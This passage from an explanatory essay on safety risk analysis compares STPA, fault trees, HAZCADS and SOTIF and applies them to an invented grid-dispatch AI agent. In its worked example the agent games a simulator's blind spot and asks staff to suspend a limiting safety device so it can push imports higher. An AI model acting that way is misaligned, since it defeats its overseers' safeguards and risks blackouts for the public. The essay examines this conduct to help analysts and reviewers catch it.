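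Thomas and Van Houdt write that an STPA team typically needs a qualified facilitator, usually someone with years of experience leading large projects, and that success is limited without one. A company that fills in the handbook's tables without such a facilitator is unlikely to match the specialists' results.

STPA also produces a list that is hard to rank. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank their hazards because likelihood estimates based on public information would have looked more reliable than they were. Leveson and Thomas point out that every entry leads back to a loss, so analysts can rank entries by how bad the loss would be. That helps when the losses differ, but it would rank all four of the grid's unsafe control actions equally, because each could black out the region.

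A utility with enough money for one improvement before the summer would still have to decide which of the four was most likely to happen. It could compare them in a fault tree, but it would then need their probabilities, which STPA does not require.

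## Combining the methods and reviewing a risk model

A utility can rank its agent's unsafe control actions without knowing how likely the agent is to take them. The analyst assumes that the agent takes one of them, then uses a fault tree to work out how likely a blackout becomes. What remains in the tree is mostly demand, lines and relays, for which the utility has records. With invented figures for one hot afternoon, the grid's four unsafe control actions compare like this:

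| Unsafe control action | Chance that the situation arises | Chance of a blackout if the agent then acts this way | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets imports above 2,000 megawatts with three lines in service | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Does not lower imports when rising demand has pushed them above 2,000 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Keeps imports at 2,000 after a line has dropped out | 0.003 | 0.5 | 0.0015 |
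| Lowers imports before the local stations have made up the difference | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.0005 |

Setting imports too high is ten times as dangerous as anything else on the list. A utility that can afford only one improvement should address that danger, unless it has good evidence that the agent would never set them that high.

### HAZCADS

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit that does research for the electricity industry, developed a method of this kind for digital controls in nuclear plants, called Hazards and Consequences Analysis for Digital Systems (HAZCADS). Analysts use STPA to find unsafe control actions, then enter them in a fault tree. Weglian, Riley and Gibson (2023) explain in *Integrating Fault Tree Analysis with System Theoretic Process Analysis* that the two are combined because STPA is very good at finding what could go wrong but has no tools for deciding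 which unsafe control actions matter most.

*Using Systems Theoretic Perspectives for Risk-Informed Cyber Hazard Analysis* (Williams and Clark, 2019) describes the original version, which Sandia National Laboratories developed for EPRI. Each unsafe control action enters the tree as an undeveloped event without a probability. The paper's example is an imaginary but realistic system that pumps water to a plant's two steam generators. The ordinary fault tree had 36 cut sets, and adding the control actions raised the number to 256. Of the 220 new cut sets, 120 combined control actions with hardware failures, and 100 contained only control actions. A count of cut sets does not measure risk, but the longer list showed that eight of the system's 18 digital components appeared in none of the cut sets, so the plant could concentrate on protecting the other ten.

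A real accident shows what the STPA half contributes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (2023), the record of a meeting at which EPRI presented HAZCADS, describes a plant where the failure of a single cooling-water sensor would shut down the turbine. Engineers replaced the sensor with three. The new controller rejected as faulty any sensor that read above 612 gallons per minute, and it shut down the turbine if it rejected all three. The normal flow was about 550, but it routinely exceeded 612 when operators switched pumps, because both pumps ran briefly at the same time. The first time operators switched pumps with the new controller, it rejected all three sensors and shut down the turbine, and the reactor shut down too. No pump or sensor had broken, and the extra sensors didn't help because all three were reading the same high flow.

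EPRI gave the design documents for this and other real events to teams who did not know what had happened. Matt Gibson of EPRI told the committee that teams using HAZCADS found the problem nearly every time. That is a developer's account of its own method, and since every case contained a flaw, it doesn't show how often the method raises false alarms. Gibson mostly credited working systematically. Another organisation, which told him its method was brainstorming, had put its best people in a room for three weeks and still missed its problems.

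### Where the probability returns

The current version of HAZCADS uses numbers, but not for the likelihood of an unsafe control action. Analysts take the plant's existing risk model, assume that the digital system fails completely, and calculate how much the yearly frequency of core damage rises. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Guidance for Addressing Common Cause Failure* (2021), a draft from the industry's trade association that uses the same approach, explains why: if nobody knows how likely the system is to fail, the analyst can deal with that by assuming that all of it does. The increase determines how strong the protection must be:

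| Increase in core damage frequency, per year | Requirement |
|---|---|
| More than 1 in 1,000 | Change the design |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Target A, the strongest protection |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Target B |
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Target C |
| 1 in 1,000,000 or less | Target D, ordinary commercial equipment |

Gibson stressed that the letters "are just sensitivities, they aren't risk". A system with target A would do great harm if it failed, but it may be very unlikely to fail.

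Up to this point, analysts haven't had to guess the probability of a design error. Suppose the increase is 1 in 1,000 and the plant wants to reduce it to 1 in a million. The protective measures then have to keep the chance of the unsafe control actions to about 1 in 1,000. Analysts score the measures against that target and count a good enough score as success. They are now making an assumption about the unknown probability, because they claim that a certain quality of design work reduces risk by a certain factor. EPRI's Mary Presley called this claim a fundamental assumption, and engineers make much the same claim under IEC 61508. In 2023 EPRI was still considering whether plants should give installed digital systems generic failure rates or leave them unquantified and test how much they matter.

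HAZCADS still improves on guessing, because the ranking comes first and doesn't depend on the guess. Its thresholds are more questionable. Vesna Dimitrijevic, a committee member, pointed out that they are absolute, while many new reactor designs have a very low calculated risk. For such a plant, an increase of 1 in a million could multiply the total risk by a thousand and still require only the weakest protection.

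An analyst who applies the method to an AI system should also take "fails completely" to mean that the system gives the worst command it could, rather than that it stops working. If the grid agent stopped, dispatchers could take over, so an agent that keeps working and fills the lines is more dangerous. The other probabilities in the tree have to match that assumption about the agent's commands.

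### Hazards without malfunction on the road

Carmakers have a separate standard for accidents in which nothing malfunctions. Their older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in a vehicle's electronics and assumes that the vehicle would be safe if it worked as intended. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), also known as ISO 21448, doesn't make that assumption. It covers "functional insufficiencies", which are gaps in the specification or limits on the system's performance, and explicitly includes those of AI-based algorithms. ISO acknowledges that one could call these insufficiencies systematic faults, but treats them separately because they need different remedies.

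The standard pairs each insufficiency with a triggering condition. ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* describes a triggering condition as a condition of a driving scenario that sets off a reaction by the system, which may lead to a hazardous event. Suppose a car's camera cannot make out a pale lorry against a bright sky. The weakness is always present, but it matters only when the car meets a pale lorry in that light. A fault tree can combine the insufficiency and the triggering condition under an AND gate or an INHIBIT gate, and the software documented in Ansys' *Safety of the Intended Function (SOTIF)* lets analysts enter both as events.

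The grid agent seems at first to fit well. The omission from its score is a gap in the specification, and a jump in demand is the triggering condition. An analyst who writes down both has to state when the omission would matter.

The fit is worse for estimating how often the condition arises. A weak camera doesn't make a car meet pale lorries more often, so test drives give a fair idea of how often it will meet one. An optimizer, however, may seek out its triggering condition or create it. Suppose the utility checks the agent's plans in a simulator that underestimates the load on one line whenever two local stations both run at minimum output. Human dispatchers ran both stations that low on one hot afternoon in 50. If the underestimate leads to a blackout 2% of the time, the risk seems to be 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 per hot afternoon. But the agent sets the output of those stations. If it learns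 that the simulator approves higher imports when both run at minimum, it can run them that way every hot afternoon, which would raise the risk to 0.02, fifty times the estimate.

An agent cannot create a heatwave, but it can recognise one and save a risky plan for that day. It cannot time a plan to a lightning strike it cannot foresee. An analyst who uses ISO's pairing for an optimizer should therefore note beside each triggering condition whether the system can create or recognise it, and whether doing so would improve its score. According to ASAM, the standard aims to show that a vehicle is safe in known scenarios and sufficiently unlikely to meet unknown dangerous ones. For an optimizer, evidence about unknown scenarios has to come from tests in which that optimizer made the choices. ISO covers attackers who exploit a vehicle's weaknesses in a separate cybersecurity standard, but an optimizer's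 search has something in common with an attacker's.

### Why keep the numbers

One could therefore doubt whether the probabilities are worth calculating. George Apostolakis, a nuclear engineer who later served on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, defended them in a 2004 article, *How Useful Is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* He mainly argued that the results should inform a decision without dictating it. In his view, they complement traditional safety requirements, and other experts should review them before anyone relies on them.

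*Assessment of Technical Feasibility of Risk-Informed Approaches and Gaps* (Azarm and Khericha, 2020), a review for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, found that regulators in civil aviation, the chemical industry and railways, as well as NASA, all use risk calculations alongside fixed requirements, never in place of them.

That greatly weakens Leveson's objection that a total leaves out the causes nobody thought of, because the fixed requirements still apply. A rule that the grid must survive the loss of any one line would have prevented the invented blackout, whatever anyone had calculated about the agent.

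Deciding whether a system is safe enough also requires a criterion, not just a list of hazards. American nuclear regulation uses numerical goals, most often for the frequency of core damage and of large early releases of radioactive material. Such goals let a regulator compare two designs or reject one. Numbers also make disagreements easier to find. Presley told the committee that a risk assessment "does not create uncertainty" but exposes it, and added that pessimistic figures are not always the right response, because exaggerating one risk can hide a real one elsewhere.

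### Guidance for frontier AI

Developers of the most capable AI systems face the same decision with less guidance. Carlucci and colleagues note that California's SB 53 requires these developers to publish frameworks for assessing catastrophic risks, including loss of control, and that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires them to evaluate and reduce systemic risks. Neither defines loss of control precisely enough for consistent oversight, and general-purpose AI has no established risk-management standard. SB 53 also requires developers to assess catastrophic risk and produce quarterly summaries, but the public documents did not name anyone responsible for either task.

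The guidance is more developed for risks where data exist. Carlucci and colleagues point to estimates of the risk that people will misuse AI for cyberattacks. For these estimates, analysts can break an attack into steps from a standard catalogue and draw on decades of experience with real attackers.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) identifies unresolved problems at every stage of risk management, from planning to mitigation. Most standards for managing AI risks predate general-purpose systems and address narrow ones. In the established process, an organisation decides how much risk is acceptable before it analyses any, then reduces the risk until it meets that criterion. The paper gives the example of a safety goal that "no single failure shall cause loss of life". By Leveson's definition, nothing failed in the blackout, so the grid agent would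 meet this goal however many people died. A criterion for AI systems should specify the loss to be prevented, whatever its cause.

### The grid model redrafted

Suppose the utility decides in advance to accept a region-wide blackout no more than once in 1,000 summers. It has corrected the agent's score and installed a device that holds imports to 2,000 megawatts. Its analysts now divide the work. They use STPA for the people and rules around the agent, a decision model for the agent itself, and a fault tree for the equipment and safeguards. Each analysis supplies something that another one needs:

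| From | To | What passes |
|---|---|---|
| STPA | Decision model | The actions open to the agent, including ways around safeguards |
| STPA | Fault tree | Unsafe control actions and the situations in which they are dangerous |
| Decision model | Fault tree | The chance of each action for each possible goal, and the line loads the agent would choose |
| Fault tree | STPA | Which actions contribute most to the risk |

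When the STPA team reviews the messages between the agent and the staff, it finds that the agent can ask the staff to suspend the limiting device for maintenance. Nobody had thought of this as a control action. The team passes it to the analyst with the decision model, who had estimated a 28% chance that the agent wants to import heavily, counting both a wrong goal and a wrong belief about the danger. Such an agent has a reason to ask, because it expects to save between 14 and 20 outage minutes on each hot afternoon when the device is off. The analysts estimate a 5% chance that it learns to ask and that the staff routinely agree.

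The fault tree for a hot afternoon then looks like this:

```
The region loses power                             [OR]
 |
 +-- A: several lines fail, whatever the agent does
 |
 +-- Heavy imports lead to a blackout              [AND]
       |
       +-- B: the agent tries to import heavily
       |
       +-- The limiting device does not hold       [OR]
       |     +-- C: the device breaks
       |     +-- D: the staff suspend the device
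       |            at the agent's request, given B
       |
       +-- E: demand jumps and overloads a line,
              given that imports are heavy
```

A has a probability of 0.00001 per afternoon from line records, C has 0.001 from tests of the device, and E has 0.02 from simulations with the lines as full as the agent would run them. B and D are fixed for the summer, so with 20 hot afternoons the third route contributes 0.28 × 0.05 × (1 − 0.98²⁰), or 0.0047. The right-hand column repeats the calculation for an agent that is certain to want heavy imports:

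| Route to a blackout | Chance per summer, with B at 28% | Chance per summer, with B at 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Lines fail, whatever the agent does | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| The device breaks | 0.0001 | 0.0004 |
| The staff suspend the device at the agent's request | 0.0047 | 0.0166 |
| Total | 0.0050 | 0.0172 |

The total of 0.005 means one blackout in 200 summers, five times the rate the utility accepts. If the analysts had used only the device's test record, they would have calculated 0.0003 and approved a system about 16 times as dangerous as they thought.

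The utility can easily fix this by removing the agent's power to request a suspension. The total then falls to 0.0003, or to 0.0006 if the agent's goal is certain to favor heavy imports. Both are below the limit of 0.001, so the utility no longer seems to need to estimate the probability of that goal.

The utility does need to be very sure the agent has no other way around the device. If the agent certainly wants heavy imports, a 0.12% chance that it can use another route all summer would bring the total back up to 0.001. If the utility trusts the 28% figure, it can tolerate a chance of about 0.7%. A good estimate of the agent's goal therefore allows some room for error about the safeguards, but not much. An alarm on measured imports, with people ready to take over from the agent, would allow more, because it would work against routes nobody has thought of, as long as the agent cannot interfere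 with the measurements.

The analysts also have to run the decision model again after every change. An agent that can no longer have the device suspended may gain by asking the staff to raise the limit, an option the analysts had no reason to include in the first version of the model. They also need to check the assumption that heavy imports are the worst thing the agent would try, because an agent whose score improved in a blackout might do something worse.

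### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer needs only the finished model and the notes behind it to ask these questions:

| Question | Sign that the answer is bad |
|---|---|
| Could somebody check each basic event before the disaster happens? | The top event reappears as a basic event, for example as "the AI's goal is unsafe" |
| Does the model include harm from parts that work as specified? | Every basic event is a breakdown, or a single box reads "the AI fails" |
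| Which goals did the analyst consider, and what would each lead the AI to do? | There is one probability for "misalignment" and no description of a goal |
| How could each safeguard be defeated by accident, and how on purpose? | One probability covers both, usually from tests of the equipment |
| How likely is each safeguard to fail when the others already have? | The analyst multiplied figures from separate tests |
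| Which uncertainties are about fixed conditions? | A wrong goal has a failure rate, or ten copies of one AI count as ten independent chances |
| What is the risk if the AI certainly tries the worst action on the list? | Nobody has calculated it, or the risk is acceptable only because of a low probability that nobody can justify |
| What did the analyst recalculate after adding a safeguard? | The risk went down, but the AI in the model behaves exactly as before |
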